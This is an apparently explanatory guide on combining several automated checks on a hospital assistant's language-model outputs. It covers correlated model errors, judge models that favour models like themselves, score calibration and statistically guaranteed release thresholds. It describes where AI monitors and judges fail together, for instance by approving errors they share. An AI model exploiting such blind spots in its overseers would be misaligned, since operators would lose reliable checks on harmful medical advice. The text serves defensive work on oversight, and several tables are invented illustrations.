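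Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the 387, so most of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because two of their members failed on the same 419 tests and the vote could not overrule both.

Differences in how programs are written are a poor guide to whether they fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the two separately, and an operator should likewise measure whether checks fail together separately from how they differ in design.

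### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
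| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column is easy to exceed, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would share mistakes on those too. But the 60% still matters for the disagreement check, because if a second model is also wrong, it will often give the same wrong answer and the check will find no disagreement.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models did so too, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

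Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Suppose two independent models are each right 90% of the time. Both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their correctness matches on 82%. If the observed match is c_obs and the expected match is c_exp, the agreement beyond chance is

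κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

With an observed match of 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. It would be 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always fail together. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, extends this formula by using the models' probabilities and counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In one study, nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing reference answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of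 a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Kim and colleagues found a related pattern in which judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They explain that a judge that shares a model's mistaken belief will mark the wrong answer as correct. So if the hospital uses a larger version of its assistant's model as the judge, it should expect some of the assistant's errors to pass.

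Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Neither study shows what causes this, and both rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect on paragraphs of medical advice is unknown. Still, replacing a model with a more capable one may reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder for other models to catch.

### Counting joint misses

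The hospital can measure dependence directly if it has enough labelled bad outputs. Staff record which checks missed each one. Here is an invented result for two checks on 200 wrong answers:

| | Disagreement catches | Disagreement misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment catches | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Entailment misses | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The entailment and disagreement checks each miss 40 of the 200 answers they should catch, or 20%. If their misses were independent, about 8 answers would get past both checks, but 24 do. The disagreement check misses 60% of the answers that the entailment check misses and only 10% of the others, so it is least reliable on the answers where the hospital most depends on it. The correlation between the two checks' misses is 0.5.

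With more than two checks, staff should also count the answers that all of them miss, because that number can't be worked out from tables that compare the checks two at a time. Staff can count these misses without knowing why the checks failed, but they need to know why to fix the problem. If most of the 24 answers came from old leaflets, the hospital should update its leaflets before it buys another model.

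Another test is to remove one check at a time and rerun the release rule on the same outputs. With separate vetoes, any additional bad outputs released are those that only the removed check caught. If removing the retrieval check releases one more wrong answer but 40 more good ones, the hospital may not need that veto. With a combined score, staff should reset the threshold after each removal to keep coverage the same, or they will confuse the effect of losing a check with the effect of changing strictness.

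This test can make two useful checks look useless if they catch the same errors, because when either check is removed, the other still catches them. Staff therefore need to rerun the test after dropping one check and before dropping another.

Rare joint misses are hard to measure. At a rate of 0.16%, 1,000 bad outputs would contain only one or two. If staff find none among 200 bad outputs, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A hospital can test for dependence large enough to cause frequent errors, but it shouldn't multiply four miss rates and present the result as a measured risk.

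### The effective number of checks

One number can summarise how much the checks overlap. Suppose n checks have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of r between pairs. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

With independent errors, it would be σ²/n. The *effective number* of checks is the number of independent checks whose average would vary just as much:

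n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Four checks with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent checks. Adding more checks of the same kind helps little, because the effective number of independent checks, n_eff, can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation among 13 model judges was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which limits n_eff to about 2.0 and 1.4 respectively.

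*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a task similar to the entailment check. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors on 1,000 sentence pairs had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time.

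Some of those errors are debatable, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the sampled pairs. But even on pairs where at least 80% agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

Using models from different companies barely reduced the correlation, which averaged 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also removed one judge at a time, and the majority vote became more accurate in six of the nine cases.

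The formula concerns the variance of an average. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that it gives the variance ratio for a plain average of errors only when the checks' errors have equal variances. It doesn't give the chance that every check misses. In the example at the start of this section, where 5% of bad outputs fool all four checks, the correlation between any two checks' misses is 0.21 and the effective number is 2.45. Someone who treated this as 2.45 independent checks would estimate a joint miss rate of 0.2^2.45, or 1.9%. The true rate is 5.1%. The effective number can warn an operator that the checks overlap, but only a count of joint misses measures what gets through. (Dependence also distorts any probability calculated as if the checks were independent.)

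### Choosing unlike judges

An operator can try to reduce dependence by choosing models that differ. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) built panels of three small judges from six models, each from a different family. A panel flagged an answer as harmful if at least two judges did. The paper tested all 20 possible panels on five models' answers to 5,000 prompts, and compared them with a panel of three copies of one Llama model. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the labels for what counted as harmful.

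In one case, a model had written a story that humiliates a character with sexist taunts. All three Llama copies passed it. A mixed panel flagged it because its Qwen and Gemma judges outvoted the Llama judge. The overall results were less clear:

| Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught: mixed, copies | Harmless answers flagged: mixed, copies |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6%, 49.6% | 3.5%, 5.4% |
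| GLM-4-32B | 41.4%, 51.4% | 4.7%, 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6%, 30.6% | 2.9%, 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5%, 37.9% | 10.8%, 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2%, 36.6% | 12.9%, 4.8% |

The figures for mixed panels are medians over the 20 panels. Chen and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, where mixed panels raised fewer false alarms and a larger share of their flags were correct. But in every row, whichever kind of panel caught more harmful answers also flagged more harmless ones. Much of the difference may therefore come from how strict the judges were, since changing a threshold also raises or lowers both counts together. The comparison also used copies of only one model, so it can't separate the benefit of variety from the quality of the individual judges.

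All the judges had the same prompt, which is a shared cause of failure. Chen and colleagues chose the pool for differences in family, size and training, but did not select the judges whose measured errors overlapped least. In Kohli's study, keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

The hospital would do better to test judges on its own labelled answers and choose those that least often miss the same errors. It should also give at least one check a separate source of information, such as the pharmacy's current list of medicines, because even a different judge could approve outdated advice if it relies on last year's leaflet.

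## When can a combined score be read as a probability?

Dependence between checks also changes what their scores mean together. Suppose half of all outputs are bad and two checks are each calibrated, so that of the outputs each check scores at 0.8, 80% are bad. If both checks give the same answer 0.8, the probability that it is bad depends on whether they used the same evidence, and the scores don't show whether they did.

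If two checks each give a probability of 0.8 and the odds were even before they ran, each check multiplies the odds by 4, because a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. When their evidence is independent, these likelihood ratios multiply, giving odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.8, which is too low. But if both checks rely on the same sentence in the same leaflet, the second adds nothing to the first. The correct probability is then 0.8, and multiplying the likelihood ratios gives a result that is too high. Noisy-or gives 0.96, which is too high in both cases.

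The share of bad outputs matters too. For two independent checks, the combined odds are

o = o₁o₂ / o₀,

where o₁ and o₂ are the odds from each check and o₀ is the odds before either one ran. If 10% of outputs are bad, o₀ is 1/9. Two checks that each give 0.2 then imply odds of 0.25 × 0.25 × 9 = 0.56, a probability of 0.36. Each check alone doubled the risk from 10% to 20%, so together they point to more than 20%. The average stays at 0.20, and at a threshold of 0.30 the system would release the answer.

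### Why averaging breaks calibration

The following table shows the first example for 1,000 outputs, 500 of them bad. Each check gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of the bad outputs and 20% of the good ones, and a score of 0.2 to the rest. The checks provide independent evidence.

| Scores from the two checks | Average | Outputs | Bad outputs | Actual share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 0.80 | 340 | 320 | 0.94 |
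| One of each | 0.50 | 320 | 160 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.2 | 0.20 | 340 | 20 | 0.06 |

Each check has an ECE of 0, but their average has an ECE of 0.10. The average is too timid at both ends.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more individually calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated if the forecasts concern the same yes-or-no event and differ on at least some cases, and the weights are fixed, positive and sum to 1. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are not spread out enough. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) also credits Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, who published a similar result in 1995.

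A short proof shows where the error comes from. Let Y be 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one, and let E stand for an average over all outputs. If a forecast p is calibrated, then E[Yp] = E[p²], because a share p of the outputs with forecast p are bad. For the weighted average P = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂, this gives

E[YP] = w E[p₁²] + (1 − w) E[p₂²].

Multiplying out P² gives

E[P²] = w E[p₁²] + (1 − w) E[p₂²] − w(1 − w) E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

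If P were calibrated, the two results would be equal, so the last term would be 0. That happens only if p₁ and p₂ are always equal.

The last term grows as the checks disagree more. Choosing checks that fail on different outputs therefore makes their plain average a worse probability, though the average may become a better guide to which outputs to hold. A related weakness is that the mean of calibrated predictions cannot use all the information they contain, as *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows.

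The hospital's four checks don't even meet the theorem's conditions. A similarity of 0.89 isn't a probability, and a toxicity score may estimate the share of readers who would object, not the probability that the answer is wrong. Errors in uncalibrated inputs could cancel out in the average, but only by chance.

Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. Two parameters, α and β, set the curve's shape and are fitted to known outcomes along with the weights. If both are 1, the average doesn't change. With α = β = 3, the averages of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 in the table become 0.94, 0.50 and 0.06, which are the correct values. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the method also works when the original forecasts aren't calibrated.

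### Three common repairs

Most operators use simpler tools. These tools all need a *calibration set*, meaning labelled outputs that the operator keeps separate from the training data.

Platt scaling corrects one score. It converts a score s to its log-odds, stretches and shifts the result, and converts it back to a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a log(s / (1 − s)) + b.

A program chooses the a and b that make the labels in the calibration set most likely. If a = 3 and b = 3, a combined score of 0.11 becomes 0.04, one of 0.23 becomes 0.35 and one of 0.36 becomes 0.78. Temperature scaling is the special case where b is 0, and it can move scores towards or away from 0.5 but not across it. All ten outputs in the first table of hospital answers scored below 0.5, so temperature scaling couldn't have moved any of them above the manager's threshold of 0.5, although Platt scaling could have.

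Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve, only that risk never falls as the score rises. It works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled outputs by score, and give each bad one the value 1 and each good one the value 0.
2. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, averaging over larger blocks where necessary, until the values never fall.

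In the same table of ten answers, only F (bad, 0.23) and G (good, 0.26) are out of order. After the fit, A to E have a probability of 0, F and G have 0.5, and H to J have 1. The ECE on these ten answers is now 0, but that isn't evidence of calibration, because the fit used their labels. A probability of 1 based on three answers is too confident. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) makes a similar objection to methods that fit corrections within bins and are then tested on the same bins.

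Logistic regression on all the scores can also correct for dependence. If we enter each check's score as log-odds, the formula for the opening example is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ log(s₁ / (1 − s₁)) + b₂ log(s₂ / (1 − s₂)).

If the checks use independent evidence and the starting odds are even, b₀ is 0 and both coefficients are 1, so the combined probability is 16/17, or about 0.94. If the checks always use the same evidence, the coefficients sum to 1 and the combined probability is 0.8. Real checks will usually fall between these two cases, and we can find out where by estimating the coefficients from the labelled outputs.

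| Repair | What the program fits | Effect on the ranking | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | None, if a is positive | Poor ranking, or errors that need a different curve |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase | Creates ties, but never reverses a pair | Poor ranking, or a shortage of labels |
| Logistic regression on all scores | A constant and one coefficient per check | Can reorder outputs | Faults that no check detects |

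Platt scaling with a positive a is strictly increasing, so every old threshold has an equivalent new one, and the hospital keeps the same choices between coverage and selective risk. Isotonic regression can remove some of those choices, because once it gives both F and G a score of 0.5, no threshold can release one and hold the other.

Fitting a regression doesn't guarantee calibration. An ordinary logistic regression makes the average predicted probability equal to the share of bad outputs in the data used for the fit, but its probabilities can still be too high for some scores and too low for others. The hospital should test the result on outputs that weren't used for the fit, and can then apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression if necessary. Jiang's fitted combination of votes and reasons was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.036.

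### Separating calibration from usefulness

The Brier score measures how good a set of probabilities is. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute them, we sort the outputs into bins by score. Let f be the share of outputs in a bin, s their average score, y the share of them that are bad, and ȳ the share of all outputs that are bad. Then

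- reliability = Σ f(s − y)², which is the calibration error, so 0 is best despite the name
- resolution = Σ f(y − ȳ)², which is high when the score separates groups of outputs with very different risks
- uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ), which depends only on how common bad outputs are.

The equation is exact if all the scores within a bin are equal, and otherwise approximate. For the two independent checks, it gives:

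| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Average of both | 0.014 | 0.132 | 0.250 | 0.131 |
| Average after correction | 0 | 0.132 | 0.250 | 0.118 |

The uncalibrated average is better than either calibrated check because averaging adds only a small calibration error and improves resolution by much more. Rescaling then removes the error, so Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem is a reason to recalibrate an average rather than avoid averaging.

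### Calibrated scores that release almost nothing

The self-ratings that Alves and Vermeersch collected looked calibrated but hardly ranked the answers. The same study tested three more scores that need no training: the average probability of the words in the answer, the probability that the answer is correct according to a specialised open model called Laya, and the language model's judgement of its own answer in a separate call. The table compares them all with the trained classifier.

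| Score | AUROC | ECE | Resolution | Released at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Word probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Judge prompt | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Self-rating | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

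Ranking the scores by expected calibration error (ECE) nearly reverses their ranking by usefulness. Across 10,705 answers, the self-ratings took only 8 distinct values and the judge's scores only 13, with most answers sharing a single value. A threshold can therefore accept nearly all answers or nearly none. At a threshold of 0.5, the self-rating accepted 91% of the wrong answers.

A calibrated score can also fail without clustering. Laya's scores covered a continuous range and matched the observed accuracy fairly well throughout, but too many wrong answers received its highest scores, so its coverage fell sharply when the target rose from 90% to 95%.

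The trained classifier's advantage was stable. Its AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.88 when Alves and Vermeersch retrained it 100 times with different random starting points. When they chose thresholds on nine-tenths of the answers and tested them on the remaining tenth, its coverage at the 95% target was 61.9%, close to the figure in the table. With the threshold for that target, 43% of the held answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so a reviewer would spend more time on real errors.

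Even the Brier score can lead an operator to the wrong choice if they compare scores before rescaling them. Before rescaling, the classifier's Brier score was 0.16, the same as a constant score's, and Laya's was 0.13. After Platt scaling, the classifier's fell to 0.09 and Laya's stayed at 0.13.

The classifier's high ECE came partly from its labels. It underestimated the probability that an answer was correct because training gave correct answers less weight, and because training questions had one reference answer while test questions often had several. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against one reference, the reliability error fell from 0.07 to 0.03. A hospital could cause a similar problem if one nurse labelled the training answers strictly and another labelled the test answers leniently.

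Alves and Vermeersch then applied the classifier to 8,724 questions from six datasets it had not trained on. The language model answered only 65% of these correctly, compared with 81% before. The classifier still ranked the answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82, but with the threshold kept at 0.5, the share of wrong answers among those released rose from 5% to 12%. This share was 6% on RelationExtraction, a set of questions about facts stated in a passage, and 25% on the reading comprehension set DROP. Even with a new threshold chosen on these same answers, the classifier could release only 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy. No other score could release more than 0.4%.

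*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such results are to be expected because a score is calibrated only for a particular distribution of questions and answers. A label such as "calibrated, ECE 0.01" means little to a hospital unless the developers also state which questions they used.

### What a low average error hides

The ECE weights each bin by its number of outputs, and most outputs may be far from the release threshold. Suppose 900 of the hospital's outputs score 0.02, and 2% of them are bad, as predicted. Another 100 score 0.19, just below a threshold of 0.20, but 39% of those are bad. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, which looks good. However, the system also releases those 100 outputs, and their risk is about twice their score. An operator should therefore compare scores with outcomes just above and below the threshold rather than rely on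 the average.

Rare, severe errors are even easier to miss. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 outputs score 0.05 and 25 of these are bad, as predicted. Ten of the 500 are about doses for children, and six of those ten are bad. The gap in this bin is 0, so the ECE does not reveal the problem. Even in their own bin, the ten answers would add only 0.0055 to the ECE.

Errors can also cancel between groups of similar size. If 100 answers all score 0.20, and the bad ones are none of the 50 about parking and 20 of the 50 about medicines, the score looks calibrated overall but is too high for parking and too low for medicines. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot correct this because they use only the score, which is the same for every answer. Calibration can also differ by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a multilingual model,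 was overconfident in all languages.

### Calibration within groups

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a score to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. A question about a child's antibiotic belongs to both "medicines" and "children". Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models. They formed groups by clustering similar questions or by asking a model yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it was about mathematics. The basic algorithm has four steps:

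1. Round the scores to a fixed set of values.
2. For every combination of a group and a value, measure the gap between the score and the actual share of bad outputs.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of outputs, and shift its scores by the size of the gap.
4. Repeat until all the gaps are small, because a correction for medicines may disturb the calibration for children.

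In the parking example, the algorithm would move the medicine answers to 0.40 and the parking answers to 0.

This procedure can fit noise because some combinations contain very few answers, so Detommaso and colleagues developed a version that corrects larger blocks of answers and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls. They tested both versions with four open models on MMLU's exam questions. The table gives the average squared gap within some subjects, where lower is better. "Plain rescaling" is a form of Platt scaling that ignores groups.

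| Subject | Before | Plain rescaling | Basic algorithm | Improved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

The improved algorithm beat plain rescaling in all 16 subjects, but usually by a small margin. The basic algorithm did worse than plain rescaling in 12 of the 16. Most of the benefit therefore came from rescaling itself, so an operator should do that first.

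Detommaso and colleagues also tested a simpler method that did about as well, a logistic regression with a variable for each group. It makes the average prediction right within each group, but not necessarily at every score. On MMLU, its overall squared error was 0.224, compared with 0.225 for the improved algorithm and 0.228 for plain rescaling. A hospital that already fits a regression to its four checks could add a variable for "about medicines" with little extra work.

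### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Topics may not be the most informative groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) also grouped answers by how the model reasoned, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Another language model assigned these groups from the written reasoning.

One result shows why this can help. After calibration by topic, the computer security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest. These accuracies are rough, since the percentages imply only about 34 answers in the first group and 53 in the second, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large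 difference.

The wider results support the idea. Fedorova and colleagues tested answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and measured Brier scores on answers they hadn't used for fitting:

| Questions | No groups | Topics | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

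Using both kinds of group lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. Calibration within topics stayed about the same, so most of the gain probably came from higher resolution. In effect, the reasoning served as an additional check. The method also lowered the Brier score for detecting unsafe answers. An operator can use it only if the model's reasoning is available. Fedorova and colleagues stress that the reasoning needn't be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, as long as it is statistically related to the score's errors.

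### Small groups and unknown groups

Multicalibration gives its weakest guarantee for rare groups. The usual definition allows each group an average squared gap between score and observed frequency of up to α/μ, where α is a chosen tolerance and μ is the group's share of all outputs. With α = 0.001, the limit for a group that makes up half of the outputs is 0.002, equivalent to a gap of about 0.04. Answers about children's doses could easily make up only 1% of outputs, and for a group of that size the limit is 0.1, equivalent to a gap of about 0.32.

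Calibration is also hard to judge in a small group. If 20 outputs all score 0.20 and the true risk is 20%, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.07 between the score and the observed share. With 2,000 outputs, the gap would be about 0.007. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend simulating a perfectly calibrated score on groups of the same sizes and comparing the worst observed ECE with the simulated ones. In their study of agents, this comparison showed that chance accounted for most of an apparent loss of calibration at some stages of a task. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead divides each group's error by the variation expected from chance.

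All of this assumes the operator knows which groups to examine. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for miscalibrated groups automatically. For each labelled answer, they compute the outcome minus the stated confidence, then average these differences over similar questions. They train the similarity measure to group questions whose differences have the same sign, with a penalty that prevents it from isolating single questions and fitting noise. On artificial data with three hidden clusters, where the overall score looked well calibrated, their estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors.

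They also tested twelve language models on four benchmarks. Many were overconfident in some hidden regions and underconfident in others, though some were biased in the same direction everywhere. Where the differences between regions were large, correcting each region separately worked better than isotonic regression or temperature scaling. A hospital could use such a search to find miscalibrated groups that nobody had thought to check, then label more answers from those groups to confirm the problem.

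The hospital may never collect enough labelled answers about children's doses to confirm that a score of 0.05 means a 5% risk. It would be safer to send every answer about children's doses to a nurse, whatever its score, and to read the score as a probability only for the kinds of question on which staff have tested it.

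## How is a release threshold set, and what can it guarantee?

Suppose staff have tested the combined score on the hospital's own questions and can read it as the probability that an answer is bad. They still have to choose the probability above which an answer is held. They can weigh the consequences of releasing a bad answer against those of holding an answer, or they can set a limit on errors and look for a threshold that meets it on labelled outputs.

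### Chow's rule

Chow, who had weighed errors against rejections in 1957, described the optimum rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises it, a classifier should abstain when the expected cost of predicting exceeds the cost of rejecting. For the hospital, let p be the probability that an answer is bad, C_bad the cost of releasing a bad answer and C_hold the cost of holding any answer. The system should release the answer if

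p × C_bad < C_hold, or equivalently p < C_hold / C_bad.

The fraction on the right is the release threshold. Suppose a nurse's review costs 1 unit, wrong parking directions cost 2 and wrong advice about a medicine costs 100. The threshold is then 0.50 for parking and 0.01 for medicines. (This assumes that the nurse corrects every bad answer. If she misses half of them, holding is worth less and both thresholds double.)

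Now take 100 parking answers and 100 medicine answers, all with a p of 0.05:

| Policy | Cost of parking answers | Cost of medicine answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| Hold all | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Release parking, hold medicines | 10 | 100 | 110 |

No single threshold on p can produce the policy with the least expected harm, because all 200 answers have the same score. The hospital could set a threshold for each subject, or hold an answer when its expected harm exceeds the harm of holding it. Under the second option, if an answer has a probability p₁ of being wrong and p₂ of being abusive, the system would hold it when p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ exceeds C_hold. Both options need information that a single combined score does not contain.

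Chow's rule doesn't need an exact probability for every answer. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rule accepts a label if its probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But for medicines, the hospital has to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, which takes a lot of labels. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

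### How many labelled outputs?

Many operators can't quantify harm, so they may prefer to set a limit on selective risk (the share of released outputs that are bad), say 5%, and look for the loosest threshold that meets it on a calibration set. The rate observed on that set is only an estimate. If 10 of 500 released outputs are bad, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher.

The usual remedy is to use a one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of bad outputs. This is the highest true rate at which a sample would have at least a 5% chance of containing as few bad outputs as were observed. The exact version for counts is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934.

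| Released outputs | Bad outputs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 9.1% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 3.4% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |

Even if none are bad, staff need 59 released outputs to support a 5% limit on the rate of bad outputs, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Only released outputs count, so at 50% coverage staff would have to label twice as many.

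These bounds are valid for a threshold that staff chose before looking at the labels. Suppose they instead use the labels to test 20 thresholds, and the true risk is just above the limit at every one. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be up to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Neighbouring thresholds release mostly the same outputs, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

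The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, so with 20 thresholds each bound must be computed at 99.75% confidence. This raises the bound for no bad outputs in 300 from 1.0% to 2.0%, and the bound for 10 in 500 from 3.4% to about 4.5%. Staff can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled outputs and computing the bound on another.

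### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice of a threshold into a series of statistical tests. The operator supplies a fixed scoring system, a calibration set, a list of candidate thresholds, a risk limit α and an acceptable chance of failure δ. For selective risk, the procedure is:

1. For each threshold, start from the assumption that the true risk is above α.
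2. Compute a p-value, the probability of seeing so few bad outputs among the released ones if the true risk were exactly α.
3. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are low enough to reject the assumption, allowing for the number of tests.
4. Use any threshold that remains, normally the one that releases the most outputs.

Here is an invented calibration set of 1,000 outputs, with α and δ both at 5%:

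| Threshold | Released | Bad among released | Observed risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.002 |
| 0.15 | 350 | 7 | 2.0% | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 16 | 3.2% | 0.034 |
| 0.25 | 650 | 29 | 4.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 800 | 56 | 7.0% | 0.99 |

Observed risk alone would lead to a threshold of 0.25, although the upper bound on risk there is about 6%. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.01 or less, so the loosest acceptable threshold is 0.15, which gives 35% coverage.

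Fixed-sequence testing does better here. The operator tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% without correction, because the procedure can go wrong only if it passes the first threshold in the sequence whose true risk is above the limit, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the example, the first three thresholds pass and 0.25 fails, so the operator uses 0.20 and coverage is 50%.

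The sequence shouldn't start at a threshold that releases very few outputs. With a limit of 5%, a threshold that releases fewer than 59 outputs fails even if all of them are good, and the procedure stops there. Staff can use past unlabelled outputs to estimate how many each threshold will release.

The procedure guarantees that the true risk at the chosen threshold is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. This holds even if the score is poor, because a poor score lowers coverage instead. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none, and the hospital would have to hold every output or accept a higher limit.

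The method can also enforce several limits at once, which helps when some harms are worse than others. The hospital might allow 5% of released answers to be wrong but only 0.5% to be abusive. For each pair of thresholds, such as one for the combined score and one for a toxicity veto, staff compute a p-value for each limit and use the larger one. To meet the stricter limit, staff need about 600 released answers with none abusive, before any correction for testing several pairs.

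### Conformal risk control

*Learn then Test* limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit an average instead. Their method needs a loss for each output, with a known maximum, that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. For the hospital, the loss can be 1 if the system releases a bad output and 0 otherwise. If a threshold releases b bad outputs out of n in the whole calibration set, the operator chooses the loosest threshold for which

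(b + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In the example, a threshold of 0.25 gives 30/1,001, or 3.0%, and a threshold of 0.30 gives 57/1,001, or 5.7%. With α at 5%, the operator would therefore use 0.25, which failed the previous test.

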